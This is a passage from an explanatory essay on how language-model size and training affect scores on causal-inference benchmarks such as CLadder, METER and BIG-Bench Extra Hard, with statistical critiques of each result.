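Larger models can also fail to improve because a misleading cue grows stronger with training. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared the probabilities that models give to pairs of sentences about possible and impossible events. In one pair, the cure for a disease is discovered either by a guest, which is unlikely, or by a medication, which is impossible. A model passes if it gives the sentence about the guest the higher probability, so chance is 50%.

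Researchers tested ten models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points during training. On the harder pairs, no model scored above chance at any of these points, and the larger ones, if anything, got worse as training went on. On easier pairs, such as a doctor and a medication, scores generally improved during training, and the larger models finished highest.

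In the difficult pairs, the impossible sentence contains the word more closely associated with its context. "Medication" often appears near "cure" and "disease", and "guest" does not, so a model that has learned these associations well will give the impossible sentence a higher probability. A statistical analysis of 35 models from other families found the same influence of word association after controlling for word frequency. More training on text teaches a model both what can happen and which words go together, but on these pairs the learned associations cancelled the benefit of knowing what can happen.

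Each English comparison used only 154 pairs, so the 95% margin of error at chance is about ±8 percentage points, and the comparisons could have missed a small benefit from size. The test also covered only one kind of impossible sentence, in which a lifeless object does something only a living being can do. The models had only been pretrained, and the researchers never asked them questions. A model could assign "medication" a higher probability as the next word and still answer correctly if asked whether a medication can discover a cure.

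## 2023–2026: tests of causal inference across model sizes

Word associations can mislead a model, but they can also produce correct answers. A model trained on many texts that mention "smoking" and "cancer" together may answer that smoking causes cancer without using any of the evidence in the question. Tests of causal inference are meant to prevent this by making the answer depend on stated facts or probabilities.

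### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. An association question asks what one observation indicates about another. An intervention question asks what would happen if someone changed something. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

The lightning-rod example from the first section shows how questions at the first two levels can have opposite answers. A rod halves the risk of fire, from 8% to 4% on hilltops and from 2% to 1% in valleys, but nine in ten barns with rods stand on hilltops, compared with one in ten barns without rods. Suppose also that half of all barns have rods, so half of all barns stand on hilltops.

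| Fire rate | With rods | Without rods | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among barns as they are now | 3.7% | 2.6% | +1.1 points |
| If all barns had rods, or none did | 2.5% | 5.0% | −2.5 points |

The observed rate for barns with rods is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 1% = 3.7%, because 90% of them stand on hilltops. If owners put a rod on every barn, the barns would stay where they are, half on hilltops and half in valleys, so the rate would be 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.5%. With *z* standing for location, the two calculations are:

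P(fire | rod) = Σ P(fire | rod, *z*) × P(*z* | rod)

P(fire | *do*(rod)) = Σ P(fire | rod, *z*) × P(*z*)

Pearl's *do*(rod) means that someone installs a rod regardless of location. The second formula is valid here because only location affects both rods and fires.

Counterfactual questions need still more information. One example is whether a lightning rod would have saved a hilltop barn that burned down without one. If rods never cause fires, they prevent half of the fires that would otherwise happen, so the probability is 50%. But if rods prevent all of those fires and start new ones in 4% of barns, a rod would certainly have saved this barn. Both accounts predict fire rates of 4% with rods and 8% without, so even an experiment that assigned rods at random could not show which is correct.

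### CLadder and the causal-parrots dispute

CLadder, published by Jin and colleagues in 2023, has about 10,000 yes/no questions covering all three levels. Each question is based on a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes, so the correct answer follows from the stated numbers and assumptions. In the causal-judgement test, by contrast, the correct answer records people's opinions. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) cites Jin and colleagues' scores of 62% for GPT-4 and 44% for the first LLaMA model. LLaMA's score is below the 50% expected from guessing, so much of the gap between the two models may come from something other than causal inference, such as unusable answers.

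Two other works from 2023 started a dispute over what such scores mean, which *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) summarises. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 outperformed all existing methods on a range of causal tests, including questions about counterfactuals and the actual cause of an event. Zečević and colleagues replied that language models are "causal parrots", which do well only because their training text states the causal relations outright.

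Larger models remember more facts, including causal ones, and might also be better at causal inference. Either could raise their scores, so a rising scaling curve can't show whether causal inference has improved. Researchers have therefore tried to remove the benefit of remembered facts, either by renaming the variables in a question or by inventing events that no training text mentions.

### Renaming the variables

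Yu and Zhou took 1,500 CLadder questions about familiar subjects, 500 for each level. They replaced the variable names in each question with placeholders, so that "smoking" might become X1 and "cancer" X2, but left the probabilities and the correct answer unchanged. A model that works from the stated numbers should do equally well on both versions, while one that relies on what it learned about smoking in training should score lower on the version with placeholders.

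The tests covered five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters and nine with 70 billion to about 1 trillion. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately. The table gives the averages for intervention questions and some of the individual results.

| Model | Parameters | Familiar names (%) | Placeholders (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 64.8 | 58.6 | 6.2 |
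| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 61.8 | 52.0 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 64.0 | 55.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 68.2 | 63.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 59.8 | 53.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 70.6 | 60.8 | 9.8 |
| Hermes 3 | 405 billion | 66.0 | 66.8 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 65.0 | 54.8 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | about 1 trillion | 63.8 | 58.8 | 5.0 |
| *Average of the five smaller models* | | 61.8 | 54.2 | 7.6 |
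| *Average of the nine larger models* | | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 |

Replacing familiar names lowered the larger models' scores almost as much as the smaller models'. Even with familiar names, the larger models scored only 2.4 points higher on average, and DeepSeek-V3 barely beat Phi-3-mini, which is less than a hundredth of its size. After renaming, scores fell 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 points on questions about smoking, but rose on questions about water. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of causal reasoning without the familiar names.

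The averages mix different model families, however. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the score with placeholders rose from 52% at 7 billion parameters to 63% at 72 billion, more than sampling error would easily explain on 500 questions. The drop from renaming also shrank from 9.8 to 5.2 points. Even the 14-billion-parameter model, after renaming, correctly answered about 75% of the simplest intervention questions, which ask whether one thing increases the chance of another.

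Some of the drop may come from questions damaged by the renaming. One published example gives the probability of a ringing alarm as 42% for people who do not drink coffee and 66% for people who do, then asks whether drinking coffee increases the chance of the alarm ringing. Qwen2.5 14B correctly answered "yes" with near certainty. The renamed version keeps "drink coffee" in the statistics but asks about "X2 coffee", which hides the connection. The model changed its answer to "no", with a probability of only 55%. In another example, freckles are X3 in the statistics but X2 in the question, so the question cannot be answered as printed.

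Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some renamed questions are slightly ungrammatical. They argue that this can't be the main cause of the drop in scores, because renaming did not lower scores on association questions or on a separate set of CLadder questions about invented words. But the models were near chance on both sets before renaming, so their scores had little room to fall. The invented-word questions are more useful as direct evidence, because they had unfamiliar names from the start and the low scores on them do not depend on the replacement procedure. Two of the five smaller models gave the same answer to nearly every intervention question, and the other three scored near chance.

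Yu and Zhou also applied the method to CRASS, the test of everyday counterfactuals that appeared in BIG-Bench. With the original wording, the nine larger models averaged 91.6%, compared with 74.8% for four of the smaller ones. When Yu and Zhou replaced every noun with a placeholder, the larger models fell to 62.0%. This drop is weaker evidence about causal reasoning than the CLadder result, because CRASS questions state no probabilities and a person who didn't know what the objects were would also struggle to answer them.

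These results come from a single preprint. The models were barred from writing out their reasoning, which matters because intervention questions can require several calculations. Attempts to let the smaller models reason in writing were inconclusive. One prompt told them to identify the causal structure and then compute the answer, but 48% of the responses contained no usable "yes" or "no". The researchers limited these responses to 256 tokens, which may have cut many of them off.

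Qwen2.5 14B improved greatly when given solved examples. With five in the prompt, it scored 72.2% on renamed questions, higher than its 64.0% on the original questions without examples. For most of the smaller models, examples narrowed the gap between original and renamed questions mainly by lowering scores on the originals.

Yu and Zhou tested one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of thought before answering. Renaming lowered its score by 3.2 points on CLadder's intervention questions and 15.7 on CRASS, roughly half the average drop for the larger models without reasoning training. About 20% of its responses had no usable answer. On 500 questions, sampling error alone could produce a difference of almost four points if renaming changed whether R1 was right on one question in five. The CLadder result therefore doesn't show whether reasoning removes the dependence on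 names or only reduces it.

### Inferring causes between invented events

Joshi and colleagues avoided familiar facts by inventing a world of 100 numbered events, with a hidden diagram of which events caused which. They wrote texts about the events' order, their locations, or what would have happened without one of them, but never stated a cause directly. After training Llama 2 models on these texts, they compared the probabilities the models gave to statements such as "event3 causes event8", the reverse, and the absence of any causal relation.

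| What the training texts stated | Correct inference | Chance | Score at 7 billion parameters | Effect of increasing size to 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | 50% | 76.9% | No clear change |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither caused the other | 33.3% | 84.5% | No clear change |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | 33.3% | 28.7% | Stayed at chance |
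| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | 50% | 53.5% | Rose above chance |

In the third row, models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all score at chance. The scores on cause-and-effect pairs are all multiples of 1/108, which suggests that the test used 108 pairs. If so, the 95% margin around chance is about ±9 percentage points, and the test could have missed a modest improvement.

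After learning only that one event came before another, all three models tended to conclude that the earlier event had caused the later one. This error, the *post hoc* fallacy, was more common in larger models, an example of inverse scaling. It resembles the word-association errors in the previous section, since causes and earlier events often occupy similar places in a text.

The models were also sensitive to word order. When the training texts always mentioned X before Y, the 7-billion-parameter model identified X as the cause in 93% of cases if the test statement used the same order, and in 2% if it reversed the order. Models with 13 and 70 billion parameters had the same weakness, but varying the order in as little as 10% of the training texts reduced it.

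Joshi and colleagues tested only what the models could infer from facts learned during training. A user would often put the relevant facts in the prompt, and the model might then draw the correct conclusion.

### When models prefer one answer

A model's preference for answering "yes" or "no" can raise or lower its score without any change in its causal reasoning. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) measured this preference using about 3,000 pairs of statements from school materials. In one pair, the statements are that the cerebellum coordinates movement and that the medulla controls coughing. Both are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

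The next table covers only pairs in which both statements are true. The last column gives the Matthews correlation between a model's answers and the correct ones. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they agree perfectly.

| Model | Explanations accepted (%) | Non-explanations rejected (%) | Average of the two (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12 | 87 | 49.5 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53 | 68 | 60.5 | 0.21 |
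| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 68 | 69.0 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85 | 64 | 74.5 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 | 73 | 50.0 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64 | 72 | 68.0 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80 | 74 | 77.0 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 84 | 71 | 77.5 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87 | 66 | 76.5 | 0.55 |

The smallest Llama model rejected almost every proposed explanation, so it did well on the false ones and badly on the true ones, and its average was at chance. The largest Llama model accepted far more of both kinds, but its average was 25 points higher, more than a greater willingness to accept explanations could produce by itself. The smallest Qwen2.5 model also scored at chance, and scores levelled off from about 14 billion parameters. The larger models accepted more true explanations but also more false ones.

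The correlation never exceeded 0.55 for any of the 21 models in the study. In the Gemma 3 family it fell from 0.43 at 12 billion parameters to 0.37 at 27 billion, as the larger model accepted 93% of the explanations but rejected only 36% of the non-explanations. Better training could raise the score without more parameters. The newer Qwen3 4B reached 0.52, nearly as high as Qwen2.5 14B.

Liu and colleagues think the models mistake similarity in meaning for explanation. Phi-4 14B accepted false explanations more often when the two statements were similar. But the false explanations it accepted had an average similarity of 0.571, compared with 0.547 for those it rejected, a difference of only about a third of a standard deviation. Similarity can therefore account for only some of the errors. Examiners may also disagree about whether one true statement explains another, so part of the plateau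 could come from the answer key.

The same problem of preference affects a result that seems to show strong improvement. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,360 cases in which an observed association makes a false causal claim tempting. In one scenario from the wider collection, golfers who use a particular brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. A model errs if it concludes that the ball improved their scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo made this kind of error in 17.3% of the cases, GPT-4 Turbo in 12.5% and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%.

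The correct answer was negative in all 1,360 cases, so a model that rejected every causal claim would make no errors. On a balanced set of 100 cases, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. GPT-5.2 and GPT-3.5 both rejected every invalid claim and accepted 90% of the valid ones, so the balanced set may have been too easy to show a difference between them.

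Newer OpenAI models did not improve steadily on counterfactual questions. GPT-3.5 answered 54.5% of 200 such questions correctly, GPT-4 Turbo 71.5% and GPT-5.2 59.5%. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often gave no definite answer when the scenario did determine one. These results can't isolate the effect of scale because OpenAI has not published the models' sizes.

A preference for particular answers can also produce a flat curve. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 112 models that accept both images and text. A model might see video frames of someone pouring liquid into a glass of a different shape, then be asked whether the amount has changed. It chooses between "the same" and two kinds of change, so chance is 33.3%. Human participants scored 98%. The task tests physical understanding rather than causal inference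 from stated evidence.

Model size explained 1.9% of the variation in scores on videos where the amount stayed the same. On matching videos where the amount changed, size explained 23.9%, and larger models tended to do better. The low figure for unchanged amounts partly reflects a tendency to answer "the same". When the researchers replaced the frames with blank images, 62 of the models still gave that answer most of the time. Because a model could score well on the unchanged amounts without understanding the video, those scores are a poor basis for a scaling curve.

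Scoring the videos in pairs removes this advantage, because a model must get both the changed and the unchanged amount right. Of the 112 models, 82 got fewer than 10% of the pairs right. Guessing each answer independently would get 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%, of the pairs right, and always answering "the same" would get none. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded 33.3%, which is three times the chance level for pairs, although Luo and colleagues call it chance.

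### Three levels from the same passage

In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote one question at each level for each of 4,145 passages, so that differences between levels would not come from different stories. One passage describes a heart patient with a blocked artery. A model must say what caused the lack of blood flow, what would happen if doctors opened the artery, and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage. Each question has five options, so chance is 20%.

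| Model (scores in %) | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.5 | 31.3 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.3 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.0 | 67.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.3 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| *People* | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

Within the Qwen3 family, scores on the first level, finding the cause, were flat from 4 to 32 billion parameters, while scores on the other two levels rose by about 18 points. With more than 4,000 questions per level, the margin of error on each score is at most about 1.5 points, so the rise is not noise. A researcher who tested only the first level could conclude that larger models had stopped improving at causal tasks.

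Remembered causal facts are unlikely to explain much of the rise. Before writing the questions, Li and colleagues gave three advanced models candidate pairs of events without the passages, and kept only the pairs that all three classified as having no inherent causal link. The results are evidence against the strongest form of the parrots argument, in which models do well only on causal relations found in their training data.

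But METER's questions are less demanding than Pearl's definitions suggest. A model can often answer them by tracing how one event in the passage leads to the next. The barn question also requires separating a misleading observed difference from the effect of an intervention. Larger models may have improved at following a story rather than at handling hidden common causes.

Training affected scores even when size was the same. Of the two 80-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Next, the one trained to reason scored 70.6% on counterfactual questions, and the one trained to follow instructions scored 64.5%. Within the Qwen3 family, telling a model to think step by step had smaller and less consistent effects, raising the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 1.7 points and lowering the 4-billion-parameter model's by 0.8.

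### Changing the training data instead of the size

Several studies have kept model size fixed and changed the training data. Joshi and colleagues supplemented some of their texts about the order of events with direct statements that one event did or did not cause another. For event pairs without such statements, the model then chose "no causal relation" more often than it named the earlier event as the cause. The extra data had reduced the *post hoc* fallacy, but these pairs were causally related in the hidden diagram, so the model had not become better at finding causes.

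Training on relevant data did not always help. Luo and colleagues also tested Cosmos Reason, which had additional training on everyday physics and on how bodies interact with their surroundings. It made similar errors on the videos of changed and unchanged amounts.

Training on simulated causal systems has had some success. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, describes earlier work by Vashishtha and colleagues, who trained models from scratch on demonstrations of causal rules, such as the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The models could apply the rules to more complex diagrams than those they had trained on. Do-PFN learns from simulated data to predict the results of interventions from observations. Both are specialised systems, so their success doesn't show that adding such data to ordinary pretraining would improve a general language model.

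Xun tested whether a larger share of intervention data would teach a small model, with 25.7 million parameters, the direction of an effect. The model trained on numerical records from simulated worlds. In the test worlds, raising X increased Y, but a hidden common cause made high values of X appear alongside low values of Y. The reversal is the same kind as in the barn example, except that the records do not include the equivalent of location.

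Raising the share of training examples about interventions from 0% to 100% did not make the model better at identifying the direction of the effect. It predicted larger effects, but they still tended to have the wrong sign. This is not very surprising, because the model's input contained only observations, which cannot in general reveal the true effect when the common cause is hidden.

Xun then kept the share at 100% and varied the records given with each question. The table shows the number of worlds in which the model got the direction right, got it backwards, or predicted almost no effect.

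| Records in the model's input | Right | Backwards | Almost no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 29 | 14 |
| Half observations, half interventions | 18 | 19 | 13 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 4 | 5 |

The middle row is the most informative because those models had some records of what happened when someone changed X, yet they still got the direction backwards in 19 of 50 worlds. When Xun removed the observations from the input, without retraining, the same model usually got the direction right. It had learned to use intervention records, but the misleading observations had interfered.

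Xun also trained models with 0.93 billion parameters, about 36 times as many. With intervention records only, the larger model got the direction right in 14 of the 50 worlds and predicted almost no effect in 33. With mixed records, it still followed the misleading observations despite its size, getting the direction backwards in about 32% of worlds, compared with 6% with intervention records only. These results come from one preprint about models that read short tables of numbers, and the larger models may have needed more training.

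## 2025–2026: harder BIG-Bench tasks and models trained to reason

By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them. Many of its questions were short and offered so few answer options that a model could often guess correctly. Kazemi and colleagues replaced it that year with BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), whose 23 tasks test similar skills with harder questions. Each task has 200 questions, except one on pronouns, which has 120.

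The 2024 models discussed earlier scored between 62% and 71% on the old causal-judgement task, roughly level with the average person but well below the task's ceiling. Its replacement, Causal Understanding, shows whether the plateau recurs with new questions and with reasoning models.

### How harder questions can flatten a curve

Kazemi and colleagues made each task harder until two reference models both scored below 70%. This leaves room for better models to improve, but it can also change the shape of the scaling curve.

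Suppose, as in the earlier example of rare facts, that the odds of a correct answer rise tenfold with each tenfold increase in model size. On an easy task, three models of increasing size might have odds of 10, 100 and 1,000 to 1, for scores of 91%, 99% and 99.9%. If a harder version divides all the odds by 10,000, the same models score 0.1%, 1% and 9%. Scores barely differ on the easy version because every model succeeds, and the two smaller models are hard to tell apart on the hard version because both almost always fail. Some BBEH tasks are this hard for GPT-4o, which scored 0% on two of them.

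Developers can also make a task harder by combining questions. BBEH's sarcasm task shows three online posts with replies, and the model must classify all three replies correctly. GPT-4o scored 38.5%. A model that judged each reply independently and was right 73% of the time would get about the same score.

Selecting harder questions about causal stories risks collecting faulty ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidate yes/no questions have the wrong answer in the key, a reference model that gives the sensible answer 80% of the time would miss 180 of the 900 sound questions and be marked wrong on 80 of the 100 faulty ones. Faulty questions would then make up 31% of those it missed, up from 10% of the original set. On a test built only from the missed questions, a model that always gave the sensible answer would score 69%. This is an extreme case, but any selection of questions that models get wrong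 tends to raise the share of faulty ones.

The pronoun task contains some doubtful answers of this kind. In one question, a student rushes to an architect's office "to review his blueprints and to fetch his jacket", and it is his first time there. According to the answer key, both belong to the student. Many readers would think at least the blueprints were the architect's.

### Causal, sports and counting tasks

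Kazemi and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, along with larger commercial models. The table compares their scores on Causal Understanding, where chance is 38%, and SportQA, a set of difficult sports questions. OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not.

| Model (scores in %) | Causal Understanding | SportQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49.0 | 12.5 |
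| Gemma 3 27B | 51.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.0 | 25.0 |
| o3-mini | 54.0 | 26.5 |

DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored 54.5% on Causal Understanding, so all six models fall within 8.5 points of each other. Within the Gemma family, at the observed rate, a tenfold increase in size would add about 7 points on the causal task and about 21 on SportQA.

With 200 questions, a random guesser would score between about 31% and 45% on the causal task 95% of the time. Even Gemma 3 4B is just above that range. Always giving the most common answer is a harder baseline to beat, and the answer key may well favour one answer. *ReSyn* (2026), which describes a method for generating training problems, applied this baseline to BBEH as a whole, using each task's most common answer. A model of around 7 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, scored below it.

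The differences between models on the causal task are less certain. If two models' results on each question are uncorrelated, the 95% margin of error for a difference at these scores is about 9.8 points, which is larger than any of the gaps. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to about 6.9 points. The 8.0- to 8.5-point gaps between Gemma 3 4B and the three highest scorers would then be significant, but the 5.5-point rise within the Gemma family still would not. Depending on the correlation, the true gain from 4 to 27 billion parameters could range from slightly below zero to 12 or 15 points.

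Repeating the test can also move a score by several points. The *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* page of Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, reports an August 2025 re-run of GPT-4o. The model scored 59.0% on Causal Understanding, 5 points more than in the original paper. That increase is twice the original gap between GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. The SportQA score hardly changed, at 24.5%.

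The causal results are best described as a plateau above chance. Models did better than guessing, but neither greater size nor reasoning training improved their scores much. If models guess whenever they have no basis for an answer, a score of 54% against a chance level of 38% means they had some basis on about 26% of the questions. The figure for Gemma 3 4B is 13%, so the apparent plateau could still include a gradual improvement.

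The effect of reasoning training can differ greatly between tasks. On object counting, GPT-4o scored 6.5% and o3-mini, which was trained to reason, scored 90.0%, a gap too large to plausibly be sampling error. The task requires a model to keep a running total through a long description, and a chain of thought lets it write the total down.

Film recommendation falls between these cases. Both larger models and reasoning models tended to score higher, and GPT-4o reached 61.0%. The task draws on knowledge of films, but a model must also compare several of them, and it can work through that comparison in writing. SportQA scores rose with model size but hardly differed between GPT-4o and o3-mini. That comparison may understate the benefit of reasoning, because o3-mini could be the smaller model and know fewer sports facts.

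Kazemi and colleagues conclude that common sense, humour and causation improve least with reasoning training and model size. The causal scores fit this conclusion, but they don't show whether the models lack an ability or the test's noisy labels limit how high any model can score. Without human scores, we don't know how often a careful person would agree with the answer key. The conclusion about size is also based on only one pair of models, so it may not hold for other families.

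A test can hide large differences between models even if its questions are sound. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested models on arguments whose conclusions may have to be withdrawn when counter-evidence appears. Twelve model set-ups solved between 1.3% and 39.3% of these problems, but all twelve scored between 81.7% and 85.5% on LogicBench, an existing set of logic questions.

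Within one model family, scores on ArgGYM rose with each increase in size. With written reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters solved 1.0%, 22.4%, 26.1% and 39.3% of the problems, respectively. The 2-billion-parameter model scored low partly because many of its answers ran past the length limit. ArgGYM states the rules for each problem in full, and software computes the correct answer, so the scores don't depend on disputed labels.

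### What reasoning training rewards

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer gets a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the version used by Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *SUPERNOVA*, the training signal for answer *i* is its advantage:

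*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_G) / *G*

where *r*ᵢ is the reward and *G* the number of answers. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right answers get an advantage of +0.75, which makes the model more likely to write similar ones, and the wrong answers get −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Suvarna and colleagues therefore discarded questions that their starting model always or never answered correctly.

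Deveci and colleagues found a clear example of this limit when they trained Qwen3.5-4B on ArgGYM problems. Its overall success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. But on one kind of problem, the model earned a reward for only one of 2,480 answers during training, and it solved no problems of that kind afterwards.

The method may also suit counting better than causal stories. A model that counts badly will rarely reach the right total, so rewards mostly go to sound reasoning. On a causal question with a 38% chance level, training also reinforces the reasoning that came before lucky guesses. Where people disagree about a cause, the reward may also favour a doubtful answer. These problems could explain part of the difference between the two BBEH tasks, although comparing finished models cannot test this directly.

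The training questions matter too. Suvarna and colleagues report that OpenReasoner-7B and OpenThinker-7B, two models trained heavily on maths and code, improved on competition maths by more than 50% over the models they were built from, but fell by up to 8% on BBEH.

Suvarna and colleagues instead trained Qwen3 models on about 25,000 questions from 31 existing language tasks. A quarter of the tasks involved temporal or causal reasoning. BBEH scores rose for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers list 13 tasks on which the 4-billion-parameter model improved substantially, including Boolean expressions, geometric shapes and shuffled objects. Causal Understanding and SportQA are not on the list.

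The absence of Causal Understanding doesn't show that the training failed on that task, because the researchers gave credit if at least one of eight attempts was right. Eight independent guesses at a 38% chance level would include a right answer about 98% of the time (1 − 0.62⁸), which leaves almost no room for a gain. This scoring method works better on tasks with a low chance level.

Film recommendation is on the list, but the 4-billion-parameter model gained only one point on it, from 64.7% to 65.7%. The larger Qwen3-8B scored lower, at 51.0%. Nearly all the film scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test had only 51 questions, so the larger model's lower score could be noise. OpenThinker3-7B scored 9.8% and OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 78.4%. Both are reasoning models of the same size, and the gap between them is far too large to be noise. Most of it must come from their training,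 including what they learned before any reasoning practice.

Further reinforcement learning also did little to improve scores on the older causal-judgement task. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that GRPO raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 59.9% to 61.0% (112 to 114 correct answers out of 187), while Qwen3-4B's fell from 59.7% to 58.8%. Four other training methods gave scores between 55% and 62%. This is weak evidence about causal judgement in particular, because scores on several other tasks also barely changed. For example, Qwen2.5-3B stayed at 73.6% on sports understanding and 84.4% on "navigate".

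All six Gopher models, the largest with 280 billion parameters, scored at chance on "navigate" when they had to answer immediately. By 2026, researchers were using a 3-billion-parameter model that answered more than four in five of the questions correctly before they trained it further. On causal judgement, the same model scored about 9 points below the 69% that Zhang and colleagues measured for related models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The prompts differed, so these scores do not form a proper scaling curve, but they are consistent with one that rises and then levels off.

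### Scores from 2026

The BBEH paper's results date from early 2025, and few later papers report a separate score for each task. Deveci and colleagues do so for Qwen3.5-4B, which they tested with written reasoning turned on before training it on ArgGYM. The table compares its scores with those of GPT-4o from the BBEH paper. GPT-4o's score on all questions is calculated from its results on the 23 tasks.

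| Scores in % | GPT-4o | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| All BBEH questions | 22.3 | 48.3 |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 8.0 | 57.5 |
| SportQA | 25.0 | 23.0 |
| Causal Understanding | 54.0 | 54.0 |

Qwen3.5-4B answered more than twice as many questions correctly overall, yet its causal score was the same. This is better evidence of uneven progress than the causal scores alone, because it shows that the model's gains elsewhere did not carry over to causal reasoning. It also shows that a small model can reach the plateau. Gemma 3 4B, which is the same size, had scored 46.0%, though the difference between the two is within the margin of error if their successes are unrelated.

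On SportQA, Qwen3.5-4B scored about 20 points higher than Gemma 3 4B. Li found that models of a given size had not become better at recalling facts, so extra stored knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The newer model may have used its chain of thought to combine facts or rule out options, or it may have followed the answer format more reliably.

After training on ArgGYM, Qwen3.5-4B scored 57.7% on Causal Understanding, a gain of 3.7 points (95% interval −0.3 to 7.8). Its score rose from 23.0% to 24.8% on SportQA and from 57.5% to 70.5% on Dyck languages. The causal gain may be real, but it is smaller than the 5-point change between two tests of GPT-4o. No Causal Understanding score appears to have been published for the largest models of 2026, so they may have risen above the plateau.

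Part of any rise on BBEH comes from models finishing more of their answers. After the ArgGYM training, Qwen3.5-4B left 7.1% of its answers incomplete at the length limit, down from 11.6%. Its score rose by 2.6 points over all the questions, but by only 1.1 points on those it completed both times, which was within the margin of error. According to *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026), the scoring program could not extract an answer from 42.9% of the BBEH responses by Llama 3.1 8B, an older model that scored 7.9% overall. If small models leave more questions unanswered than large ones, a rising curve partly reflects the ability to produce a readable answer.

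Overall BBEH scores barely reflect performance on the causal task, especially when they use the harmonic mean, which the developers recommend for the full collection and which gives most weight to the lowest scores. Adding one point to each of GPT-4o's 23 task scores, to avoid dividing by zero, and then dividing 23 by the sum of the reciprocals reproduces its published score of 6.0%. Its ordinary average is 22.8%. If GPT-4o had answered every causal question correctly, its harmonic mean would have risen only from 6.05% to 6.06%.

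In the re-run by Inspect Evals, GPT-4o's ordinary average fell to 22.1%, but its harmonic mean rose to 7.9%. The harmonic mean rose because GPT-4o answered four more questions correctly, out of 600, in the three tasks where it had originally scored 0% or 0.5%.

LLM Stats' leaderboard page *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* lists Google's Gemma 4 31B at 74.4%, compared with 44.8%, which it gives as the best average when BBEH appeared. Such leaderboards copy scores from several sources and may mix averaging methods. Even if 74.4% is an ordinary average, a model could reach it without improving on Causal Understanding, which makes up only 200 of the 4,520 questions.

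## What flat curves show about the claim that scale alone is enough

Qwen3.5-4B did far better than GPT-4o on BBEH as a whole despite having only 4 billion parameters, so something other than size has probably improved. Whether this result counts against the claim that scale alone is enough depends on what "scale" includes.

### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that models need only more parameters. It is hard to find anyone who defends this *parameters-only* claim, and there is already evidence against it, because Chinchilla outperformed the much larger Gopher.

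The *pretraining* claim adds more text and more pretraining compute. The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the argument for it into steps and credited similar arguments to two other writers, gwern and bmk:

1. More data and compute keep lowering the pretraining loss, and this takes no new ideas.
2. The loss might fall until nothing predictable is left in the text.
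3. A model that predicted text that well would have most human abilities, because the text includes mathematicians' proofs and economists' debates.
4. Increases in scale that people can afford make models noticeably more capable.

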